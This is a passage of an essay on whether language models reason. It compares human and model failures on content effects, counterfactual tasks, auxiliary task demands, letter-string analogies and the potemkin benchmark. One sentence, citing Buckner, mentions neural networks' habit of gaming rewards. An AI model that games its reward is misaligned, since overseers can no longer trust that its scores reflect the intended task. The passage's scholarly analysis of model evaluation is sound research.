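People may also fail because they aren't paying attention. Studdiford and Lupyan's 142 participants averaged only 71% on two-option questions about everyday events, even after the researchers had excluded 20 others for failing attention checks or answering too fast. To test whether people were guessing, they recruited a second group of 70 and repeated questions that these participants had got wrong. A wrong answer the first time raised the odds of a wrong answer the second time almost fourfold, and people wrote justifications for their mistakes. Random guessing would not produce this pattern, but careless reading might, because someone who skims a sentence can misread it the same way twice.

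### Whether people were reasoning when they failed

The argument needs people to have been reasoning on the items they got wrong. People who can reason don't always do so, so the second premise, that people reason, may not hold for those items, even though it looks like the safest of the three.

The best-studied failures of this kind are content effects, in which the subject matter of a problem changes how people handle its logic. For example, people tend to notice that this argument is invalid: all students read, some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Many more people accept the argument if "are professors" is replaced with "write essays", although the logic is identical. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

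In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to people and to models of the time, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. In the easiest kind, they had to work out what follows if, say, puddles are bigger than seas. Content made little difference to how people or models did on these. On arguments like the one about students, both strongly tended to call an argument valid when they had reason to believe its conclusion.

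The hardest task was the Wason selection task, in which a solver has to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. If the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", the right cards to turn over are D and 7, but most people pick D and 3. People find the task easier when the rule is about who is old enough to drink, even though the logic is the same.

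The preprint *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that people as a whole did not score significantly above chance on the Wason problems. Paying a second group a bonus for good performance made no significant difference, so lack of motivation is probably not the explanation. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did beat chance, but only when the rule was realistic. The models were generally more accurate than people but also showed larger content effects, so under a literal parity standard they pass on accuracy and fail on content effects. Failing them would be unfair, because most people were at or below chance on every version and their accuracy could not fall much further. People's small content effect may be another floor effect.

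Whether these people were reasoning depends on what the word means. If reasoning means applying rules regardless of content, then people aren't reasoning when they accept a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. In that case, the human results don't change the first figure in the calculation, and show only that people often don't reason either. Lampinen and colleagues reject that strict definition. They suggest that abstract reasoning may come in degrees and depend on content, in people and models alike. On their definition the second premise holds, but the conclusion matters less, because a system can "reason" and still get the answer wrong whenever the content is misleading.

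In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, when Ali turns on the stove while the coffee is on the table, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced coffee, fewer than 1% gave the correct answer. Readers may assume that nobody mentions a stove without a reason, much as they assume that kisses are mutual, but this alone doesn't explain why stew and coffee should differ. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. A critic who thinks that models only match patterns can accept these findings, but has to give up the claim that people solve such problems in some other way.

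Someone can also have an ability and fail to use it. Lupyan found in earlier work that people who can state the rule for telling even numbers from odd ones often mistake 798 for odd. Something similar may be true of models. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an analysis by Kim and colleagues, who traced the internal workings of language models and found reasoning mechanisms that don't depend on content but are entangled with knowledge of the world. This finding supports the argument better than any human result, because it bears directly on whether a machine's performance would still drop if it had the ability.

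### Whether people and models met the same obstacle

The calculation requires a failure rate for machines that reason. Even an accurate human failure rate can substitute for it only if the same thing makes the items hard for both people and such machines.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people and small models on computer code deliberately made hard to read. Tasks that were harder for people tended to be harder for the reasoning models too, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. Models tuned for coding or for following instructions showed almost no correlation. Even for the reasoning models, the causes of failure seem to differ from those in people. Memory load had a negligible effect on the models, which suggests that they went wrong in carrying out the logical steps, while people have trouble keeping everything in mind. If people fail because of limited memory,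 their failure rate is a poor guide to how often a model without that limit will fail.

The same goes for order effects. People tend to give too much weight to what they read first, and language models have a similar bias. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces part of the models' bias to a design feature that lets each word draw only on the words before it. Nobody would explain the human bias that way. The survey also separates errors that people typically avoid from errors that reproduce human biases. Pointing out that people also fail can excuse only the second kind.

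Even there, the excuse is weaker if models copy human mistakes. Lampinen and colleagues see two possible origins for content effects in models. Models may develop them independently, because believable statements are more common in text and expecting such statements improves prediction, or they may copy the mistakes of the people who wrote the text. In the second case, a system that only imitated human writing would also fail where people fail, so human failures would raise the chance of a drop for non-reasoners as well as reasoners. If that chance goes from 20% to 70% for reasoners and from 80% to 95% for non-reasoners, the belief that a model reasons is 42% after a drop, slightly lower than if only the chance for reasoners had changed.

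Sometimes the obstacle is so specific to models that a human baseline would hardly help. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors lower accuracy in recent models, while filler words do little harm. Keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with its thinking mode on, 1.6 times the drop with it off. Models receive text in chunks, and a slip can turn one familiar chunk into several unfamiliar ones. We can therefore learn little about how a reasoning model would handle misspelt words from how well people read them. A misleading detail, by contrast, works through the meaning of the text. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a red herring to graduate economics problems lowered models' scores by about twelve points. The most useful comparison for that result would be how many points economics students lose when given the same red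 herrings.

### The untested people in *Reasoning or Reciting?*

Wu and colleagues did not test people on their counterfactual tasks, so their view that people could cope, given enough time to think and revise, is only a hypothesis. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024), a news article about the study, goes a little further. It contrasts models that did no better than guessing on altered chess openings with human players, who "are expected" to manage given enough time. That expectation is very plausible for chess players but much less obvious for a random group of adults adding in base 11.

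The models may not have had enough time either, meaning room to work out an answer. Wu and colleagues concede that this is arguable. They gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition in each base, which narrowed the gap but left it substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

Wu and colleagues also concede that some of the altered tasks may be harder in themselves. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. In another task, the model has to name a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key. Musicians often do this in two steps, recalling the note in the usual key and then transposing it. The second step adds a chance of error, so even a competent musician might do worse in the unusual key. They answer that relying on the two-step method may itself be a sign of overfitting, or learning the familiar case too narrowly, which would mean that many musicians have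 overfitted too.

All the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which is informative even without human data. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because base 16 needs six extra digits and is much further from base 10 than 9 or 11 is. But bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models had probably seen far more of them. This suggests that familiarity caused part of the drop in accuracy outside base 10. Programmers might show the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that models lack a general procedure for addition, but it is better evidence of that than the average drop is.

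### From a weaker objection to positive evidence

In every row above, a drop either lowers belief that the model reasons or leaves it at 50%, where it started. Showing that people fail too can remove an objection to the claim that the model reasons, but support for that claim has to come from other evidence. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) rebuts four common criticisms of neural networks by showing that people have similar faults, including opaque decisions and a habit of gaming rewards. He says explicitly that he isn't trying to establish a deep similarity between networks and human minds, and he leaves open whether what networks learn transfers to radically different tasks.

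On several of the items in this debate, the best models now do well enough that their errors don't need to be excused by pointing to human ones. In Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, against 71% for people. Content effects have also shrunk. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) measured how much accuracy 14 models lost when logic and believability conflicted. The average loss was 10.8 points and the worst was 46.9, but the top models lost less than 2. Those figures probably understate the effect, because half of the 160 problems used nonsense words such as "blargs", which nobody has beliefs about. Still, a loss of less than 2 points would be hard to describe as a human weakness that the top models share.

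A model that gets 90% on questions where people get 71% evidently doesn't share all of people's difficulties. If the same model does worse on some other altered problem, the fact that people also do worse there is therefore weaker evidence that a reasoning machine would.

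## When a failure comes from something other than the ability tested

One reason to discount a model's drop in score on altered test items is that people fail them too. Another is that the model has the ability being tested, but something else about the test prevented it from showing that ability. Webb and colleagues made this second argument when they attributed GPT-4's poor scores on problems with a rearranged alphabet to trouble with counting. The argument can hold even when people find the altered items easy, but it needs its own evidence.

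By 2020, machine-learning systems were approaching human accuracy on many tasks and even predicting activity in the human brain, yet they also failed in strange ways that people don't. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that such a failure might reflect a deep difference in ability or only a superficial one. To find out which, he argued, researchers should distinguish a machine's performance from its competence and allow for the particular constraints under which it works. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from computer vision. An earlier study had found a difference between people and machines in recognising objects, but the difference disappeared when Funke, Borowski and colleagues made the conditions more equal.

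### Three ways to block an ability

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test of it. They describe three things that can cause a language model to fail despite having the ability.

A model can fail a test because of an auxiliary demand. Millière and Rathkopf count a requirement as an auxiliary demand if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. For example, a prompt that asks which of two sentences is better English requires a sense of grammar, but the model must also interpret the question and express a verdict.

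A model may also fail because it has too little computation available when it answers. Most language models cannot solve certain problems that take many steps if they have to answer immediately. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. In one test, it had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ____ were too big. It favoured "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more. The question stayed the same, so the wrong answer didn't show that the model was unable to solve it.

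The remaining cause is interference between mechanisms. Researchers have studied this in small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network can develop a general procedure for addition while it still holds sums it memorised earlier. Until further training removes those sums, they interfere with its answers to new problems, so the network scores badly even though it has the general procedure.

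Interference could explain why GPT-4 sometimes reverted to the ordinary alphabet after receiving one in a different order. A model with a strong habit of using the old order might make this mistake whether or not it could use the new one. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to suppress the habit inside the model and see whether correct answers appeared.

### Asking for a judgment or reading a probability

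Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much an auxiliary demand can affect a model's performance. They took the idea from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can speak, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

Hu and Frank also explain why a test with fewer auxiliary demands isn't simply an easier test. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still arithmetic. Presenting the same sum as a word problem also requires the test-taker to extract it from a story.

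Hu and Frank's grammar test used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one version, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, and it had to reply 1 or 2. In the other, they calculated the probability that the model gave to each sentence without a prompt, and counted a success if the grammatical one was more probable. They tested 13 downloadable models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

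The models generally did better when Hu and Frank read the probabilities. Two model families, Pythia and OLMo, did barely better than chance when they had to answer the question. Someone who relied on the question alone might have concluded that these models could not tell the sentences apart.

The difference between the two methods shrank as models got larger, although the statistical evidence for grammar was weak (P = 0.046). The evidence was stronger for word prediction and for Webb's digit matrices, where Hu and Frank compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list. If the difference keeps shrinking with size, trouble with question format is a less plausible explanation for failures in today's leading models than in the models in this study, none of which had been trained to follow instructions.

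A test with low demands can also make a model look better than it is. Hu and Frank used trick questions, such as asking how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting. When they compared only the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers, small models gave the correct one a slightly higher probability, but they gave a much higher probability to odd answers that were neither correct nor tempting. The comparison therefore credited small models with a preference that would rarely have appeared in their written answers. Larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer, so format alone does not explain their failure.

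*Language Models as Models of Language* describes two objections that some linguists have to using probabilities at all: researchers can't obtain equivalent probabilities from people, and a sentence either breaks a rule of grammar or doesn't, regardless of the sentence it is compared with. The first is a real limitation, because the purest test of a model may have no matched human baseline. The second is weaker, because the comparison is meant to reveal whether a model is sensitive to the rule, and differences in probability strongly predict human judgments. When Jennifer Hu and others applied this method to sentences that models had judged poorly when asked directly, the models did almost perfectly on most types. The exception was sentences with clauses nested in the middle, where people were also close to chance.

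### Nested sentences, with and without examples

The best-known case of unequal conditions distorting a comparison with people also involves nested sentences. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In a sentence that begins "The keys that the man holds are", each verb must agree with its own noun. The largest GPT-2 made almost no mistakes on such sentences.

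Lakretz and colleagues then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are". With plural nouns on both sides of "man", all four models preferred the wrong verb, "hold", more than half the time. People in an earlier experiment in Italian had also found the inner verb difficult but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models handled nested structures poorly.

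This is the comparison that Lampinen repeated with examples in the models' prompts, to make up for the instructions and practice that only the people had received. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports what happened with two sizes of the model Chinchilla:

| Model | Two examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | At least as good as people, and better on more complex nesting | Significantly better than with two |
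| 70 billion parameters | Better than people on almost all structures | Significantly better than with two |

Two example sentences contain less information than the instructions that people had received, so the new comparison did not obviously favour the models.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Lampinen used Chinchilla, which is much larger than the GPT-2 model Lakretz and colleagues used. But GPT-3, which is larger than either version of Chinchilla, also failed to beat chance on the hard condition when given no examples.

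A critic could suspect that the examples taught the model a trick, such as matching the inner verb to the second noun, but people might have learned a trick during the experiment too. When Lampinen reanalysed the human data, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures, even after training. If their later answers count as evidence of an ability they already had, a model's answers after two examples should count too.

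Equal treatment can also mean giving a model no examples. *Irish-BLiMP* (2025) tested people and models on Irish grammar without examples. People scored 90.1%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 73.5%. The study also tested models with five examples in the prompt, but treated those results separately because the people had received none.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) questions whether language models have a competence that can differ from their performance. It notes that in people, the distinction explains why limited memory makes "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" hard to process even though their grammar allows it. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how current language models handle such sentences.

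That is a fair objection to borrowing the human explanation, but it doesn't rule out other obstacles. Lampinen's examples changed the models' answers without adding to their memory. Models may also have fewer problems with memory here. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that stronger models now outperform people on doubly nested sentences, so on these sentences it is the human errors that need to be explained by something other than ability.

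### What an excuse must predict

If researchers can blame any failure on some auxiliary demand, no test could ever show that a model lacks an ability. A common way of defining abilities makes this problem worse. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, on which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under appropriate conditions when it "tries". Researchers who choose the appropriate conditions after seeing the results can explain away any failure.

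Anyone who blames a model's failure on something other than the ability tested has to name the task demand responsible. If the explanation is right, removing that demand should eliminate the failure, and adding it to a task the model can already do should cause one.

Hu and Frank's experiment on predicting words illustrates the second test. Their models had been built to predict the next word in a text, so they could certainly do it. Hu and Frank measured the probability of the last word of a passage, then measured it again after adding a question about which word was most likely to come next. The correct word generally became less probable. Since the models had the ability, the question must have caused the drop.

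*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) applies the first test to conversation. An assistant talks with a user and then guesses what task the user has in mind. Human assistants guessed correctly 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. When the models instead read the human assistants' conversations, the median rose to 49.5%. The models could infer the task from a good conversation but were bad at conducting one.

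Whether that excuses them depends on the ability in question. Conversation is an auxiliary demand in a test of inference, but it is a large part of what people want from an assistant. The second prediction, that people would do worse if they had to guess from the models' conversations, also hasn't been tested yet.

Removing a demand from a task must not give away the answer or change the task so that it no longer tests the ability. One way to check this is to give the same help to a system known to lack the ability and confirm that it still fails. If the removal meets these conditions and the model then succeeds, its success is evidence that it has the ability, as well as a reason to ignore the earlier failure.

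### Was counting the obstacle?

In the alphabet dispute, the supposed demand is counting along an unfamiliar list. Webb and colleagues argue that counting is a separate process from reasoning by analogy, and that a machine may be good at one and bad at the other.

Lewis and Mitchell reply that understanding what "next" and "previous" mean in a new order is the ability the altered alphabet was meant to test. They add that counting was never supposed to matter in these puzzles. Hofstadter and Mitchell had written that problems should not depend on facts such as "t" coming eleven letters after "i".

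Finding the next letter and measuring the distance between two letters are somewhat different skills. To turn p d i c into p d i s, a solver has to notice that the last letter moves one step and then find the letter after c. Someone who could do this only in the ordinary alphabet would have a very limited idea of what "next" means, so finding the next letter is hard to separate from the analogy. Measuring the distance between two letters is closer to arithmetic. It is therefore more reasonable to blame a failure on something other than analogy in Hodel and West's problems, which use steps of two, than in Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, which use steps of one.

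Millière and Rathkopf argue that a solver has to keep track of how many times to move along the alphabet, even with steps of one letter. They think this may not be hard for people who can look back at the alphabet. Webb and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4 did worse with two-letter steps, which suggests that keeping track is hard for people too. The effect was not significant for GPT-4 with code (P = 0.066), but with only 60 problems of each kind, that is weak evidence that the effect had disappeared.

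Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks measured how well the models could find a letter's neighbour. For the rearranged alphabets, the results below cover only questions where at least one of the two letters had moved.

| Model | Next letter | Previous letter | Next symbol | Previous symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82% | Not tested | 100% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 75% | 94% | 94% |
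| GPT-4 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 got a quarter of the questions about previous letters wrong, so trouble finding neighbouring letters could explain some of its failures. This explanation hardly works for GPT-4. If GPT-4 found each neighbouring letter correctly 97% of the time and a problem required five of them, it would get all five right 86% of the time.

The symbol results are stronger evidence against the excuse. Lewis and Mitchell wrote 40 symbol problems without generalizations, using two ten-symbol alphabets. All 40 involved replacing a symbol with the next or previous one. GPT-4 had correctly named every neighbour in those alphabets, yet its accuracy fell most steeply on these problems, so it must have had trouble with something other than finding a single neighbour.

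The checks don't rule out every obstacle. Each required only one neighbour, while an analogy requires the solver to compare several letters, work out what changed and apply the change to a new string. GPT-4 may have been able to do each step but not combine them. Combining the steps is a large part of solving an analogy, though, so it would be odd to call it an auxiliary demand.

Counting also doesn't explain why the models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in the digit matrices, and neither does misreading the grid. GPT-4 identified the blank's position in all nine cases and GPT-3.5 in only six, yet both models' scores fell by 33.3 points. If misreading had caused the drop, GPT-3.5's score should have fallen further. Nine cases are very few, but the result doesn't support misreading as the explanation.

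### Whether code removes the right obstacle

The best evidence for the counting explanation is that GPT-4 did much better when it could run code. The first prediction seems to hold, because most of the deficit disappeared when the model no longer had to do the counting itself.

However, the code may have removed more than the need to count. It turned b f z t and b f z n into 5 6 7 8 and 5 6 7 9, ordinary number sequences that GPT-4 had seen many times in training. A model that could reason only about familiar sequences would also improve after this translation. Lewis and Mitchell note that the code helped less with repairing and sorting sequences, where translation into numbers was less useful. Webb and colleagues did not try the code on their critics' symbol alphabets.

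In GPT-4's favour, it translated the letters unprompted, and its correct answers usually came with accurate explanations. Finding a familiar problem inside an unfamiliar one is a good example of abstraction. Webb and colleagues say that GPT-4 used code only to find the letters' positions, so the model still had to work out what had changed. Even if a program had done the whole calculation, GPT-4 would have had to write one that expressed the right rule.

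It is less clear whether that ability belongs to GPT-4 or to GPT-4 with a code interpreter. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a system can have an ability that the model inside it lacks, and compare a model's external tools to a notebook that a person relies on. The code experiment shows that GPT-4 with the interpreter could solve many of these problems, but not that GPT-4 could have solved them alone if counting had been easier.

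A cleaner experiment would give GPT-4 a list of neighbours, such as "f comes after b" and "z comes after f", without numbers. The model would no longer have to search the alphabet, but the order would still be unfamiliar. If its score on one-step problems rose to the human level, that would support Webb and colleagues' explanation. If it stayed low, the unfamiliar order would be the more likely cause.

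The second prediction needs an experiment with the ordinary alphabet. If a b c d becomes a b c i, the last letter has moved five places. If counting is the obstacle, GPT-4 should do badly on problems like this when it can't use code, even though it knows the alphabet. Good performance would be strong evidence against the counting explanation.

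## Whether a model must make humanlike errors

A model that scores as well as people on a fair test may still miss different questions. Suppose two solvers each get 80 out of 100 sums right. One misses the 20 longest, and the other misses the 20 whose answers end in 7 or 8. On a new test of only long sums, the first solver would get almost everything wrong, while the second would still score about 80%. Their scores were equal only because of the mix of questions on the original test.

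Some defenders of the humanlikeness standard also want a model to make mistakes where people do, and similar kinds of mistakes. GPT-4 did not always do this on letter-string problems.

### Measuring shared errors

Error consistency is the extent to which two solvers succeed and fail on the same items, beyond what their scores alone would produce. If two solvers each score 80% and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They will therefore agree on 68% of items by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, corrects for this:

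κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The rows below show four ways in which two solvers could each get 80 out of 100 items right.

| Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 64 | 4 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 75 | 15 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Two people don't make identical mistakes, so a fair target for a model's kappa with people is the average kappa between people, not 1. Kappa doesn't account for which wrong answers were given. If one solver calls a picture of a bear a dog and another calls it a chair, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

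### Keystones and potemkins

The best argument for caring about humanlike errors is the one about exams: a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Mancoridis and colleagues state it formally, using three definitions:

- An **interpretation** of a concept is a function *f* that marks every relevant string, such as a poem or a proposed definition, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**.
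- A **keystone** is a minimal set of strings that only the correct human interpretation marks entirely correctly. Anyone whose interpretation is one that people actually have, and who agrees with *f\** on the whole set, must have *f\** itself.
- A **potemkin** is a string that a model marks wrongly even though it marked the whole keystone correctly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades.

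Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any poem of three lines. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because only someone with the correct idea will reject it. A model that accepts 5-7-5 poems unless they mention snow would also reject the 5-8-5 poem, so it would pass the test. But it would be wrong about every haiku that mentions snow, and each of those is a potemkin.

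The framework does not account for slips. A person who knows exactly what a haiku is may still miscount a syllable, and a single miscount would make that person's *f* differ from *f\**. To apply the definitions to real people or models, researchers have to distinguish occasional mistakes from a misunderstanding of the concept.

### What the potemkin benchmark measured

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated the definition of each concept as its keystone, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate examples that met constraints, and edit examples to make them fit the concept or stop fitting it.

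| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this share so that guessing would give a rate of 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, undoes the doubling by halving the rates for all three tasks. Only the classification rate had been doubled, so the reply understates how often the models failed at generating and editing.

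These averages combine very different results. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for generating examples was 71% in game theory, 40% for literary techniques and 16% for psychological biases. Some of the game theory tasks were demanding. One required the model to fill in a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall rate for editing mostly reflects that one subject.

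In classification, the models did worst on psychological biases, getting about 35% wrong. They had to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a given bias, and the answer key was the majority vote of three psychologists. Some of the disagreement with the key may be reasonable, since it isn't obvious from a short post whether someone is, say, overestimating how much others notice them.

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. To address whether people would fail them too, they presented selected model mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. These examples show that some of the errors are strange, but they do not show how often people who can define a concept fail to use it. Many students who can define Pareto optimality would probably fail to construct that table of payoffs on their first try.

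The LessWrong reply makes a related objection, that students can memorise definitions without understanding them. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The reply's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. That doubt seems right for haiku and rhymes, but nobody has measured how often people fail.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. They then counted it as understanding the concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly. Adding the examples to the keystone helped only modestly. But requiring ten correct answers is strict, because someone with a 90% chance on each question would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

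### Wrong ideas and inconsistent ones

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues think this combination can't be reconciled with any human understanding of rhyme. But they formally define an interpretation as a set of verdicts about which strings are valid, and GPT-4o's verdict on its own lines was correct. It failed to produce a valid string, but that doesn't clearly show that it had a wrong idea of what an ABAB scheme is.

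Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often nine models contradict themselves by having each write examples and non-examples of each concept, then judge its own work in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so in 2% or less. If a model gives conflicting verdicts, no single function *f* describes its interpretation, so its problem is different from that of a person who consistently applies the wrong definition of a haiku.

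DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself, yet it failed 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. Inconsistent judgment therefore can't explain most of its failures, which may come from a stable misunderstanding or the difficulty of the tasks.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write and answer new questions related to ones they had answered correctly. The models then graded their own answers, along with versions they had deliberately spoiled. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. The researchers treat the resulting rate as a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may overlook its own mistakes. But the figure may also include cases where a model failed to spoil an answer and then correctly graded it as right. Such a model followed an instruction badly, which is a different problem from misunderstanding the concept.

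All these models are now old, and there appears to be no published rerun of the benchmark on their successors. The nearest recent evidence concerns theory of mind. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise a character's mental state with how well they use it to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On another, the gaps ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 points. The researchers' interventions recovered some of the lost accuracy, so part of the gap reflects knowledge the models had but did not use.

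### Catching misunderstandings that people never have

A test can be valid for models even if they misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues show formally that keystones are valid for models *if* models can have exactly the interpretations that people can have. Elsewhere they write that benchmarks are valid *only if* models misunderstand concepts as people do. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and it is false.

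For example, the model that rejects haiku about snow fails if the test includes one correct haiku about snow. The test is then valid for both people and this model, even though no person shares the model's misunderstanding. In general, a test is valid for a model if every wrong interpretation available to the model gives a wrong answer to at least one item. A model can meet this condition by having the same misunderstandings as people, or only some of them. A model with entirely different misunderstandings can also meet it if the test contains items that expose them.

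Some limit on the possible misunderstandings is still necessary. If a model could have any interpretation at all, a valid test would have to include every string, because the model might be wrong only about a string the test left out.

Examiners know much less about how models go wrong than about how people do, which is a good reason to distrust an old exam as a test of a new model. They can address this by studying the model's errors and writing questions that expose them, even if those errors remain unlike human ones.

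Random sampling can avoid the problem. If a model gets 5% of the cases that someone cares about wrong, the chance that it answers 100 randomly chosen cases correctly is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, whatever the pattern of its errors. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a score on a random sample carries over to other questions from the same source. They are concerned with exams as evidence about quite different tasks, such as whether a model that passes a medical exam can treat patients. An examiner would then have to sample those tasks too, which is often expensive and sometimes impossible.

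### A network trained to make human mistakes

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made human errors part of what their network had to learn. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they taught 25 people a small invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times or reversing the order of two parts. After studying 14 examples, the participants translated new combinations of words and got 80.7% right.

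Many of the mistakes people made followed a pattern. Sometimes they translated every word into exactly one circle, as if there were no operations. Sometimes they kept the circles in the same order as the words when they should have reversed them.

Lake and Baroni trained a neural network on a long series of such languages, with new meanings for the words each time. They added both kinds of mistake to its training answers. The network then got 82.4% right on the human test and made both kinds of mistake, though not in the same proportions as people. Lake and Baroni also compared models by how well they predicted people's actual answers, right or wrong. The network whose training included mistakes predicted these answers better than one trained only on correct answers.

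The experiment shows that a network can combine familiar words in new ways and also make errors somewhat like people's. Lake and Baroni added the errors separately, so the experiment doesn't show that combining words depends on making them. A network trained only on correct answers also has to work out what new words mean and combine them. It would be odd to say that this network lacks the abstraction because it wasn't trained to make mistakes about the order of the circles. The mistakes make the network a better model of people, which was one of Lake and Baroni's aims.

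### Following a rule more strictly than people do

A model can also differ from people by applying an abstract rule more readily. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the number game, where a solver sees a few numbers produced by an unknown program and judges whether another number is likely to come next. After 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people said 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten of their runs, giving the reason that all the numbers were odd. People seem to have hedged between that rule and the simpler observation that the numbers were all in the teens and thirties.

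"Odd numbers" is the more abstract of the two ideas, so the models' answers are less human but no less abstract. Those answers aren't clearly better, though. If the program picks numbers from 1 to 100, there are 50 odd numbers but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39. Three numbers drawn at random from the smaller set are eight times as likely to be 15, 39 and 35 as three drawn from the odd numbers. So people's caution about 41 is reasonable, unless they already had good reason to expect a rule like "odd numbers".

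The case comes from CogGym, a collection of 258 psychology experiments used to compare 50 models with people. The researchers picked it from the most extreme disagreements and describe those examples as illustrative, not representative. Other examples reflect much worse on the models. In one, the task was to say whether the object under a cloth was a bicycle or a table, and 97% of people correctly chose the bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose the table every time, because the outline of the cloth looked like a flat surface with legs. This unhumanlike error is clearly a failure to work out how cloth hangs over a shape.

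Wu, Wang and colleagues doubt that greater capability usually explains why the models differ from people. Only 11 of the 258 experiments came with accuracy figures. On these, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The better Gemini did relative to people, the more closely its answers resembled theirs (a correlation of 0.72). With only 11 experiments, the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to very strong, but these results give no evidence that greater skill makes a model less humanlike. Most of the other experiments involve judgments with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, so differing from people on them isn't an error.

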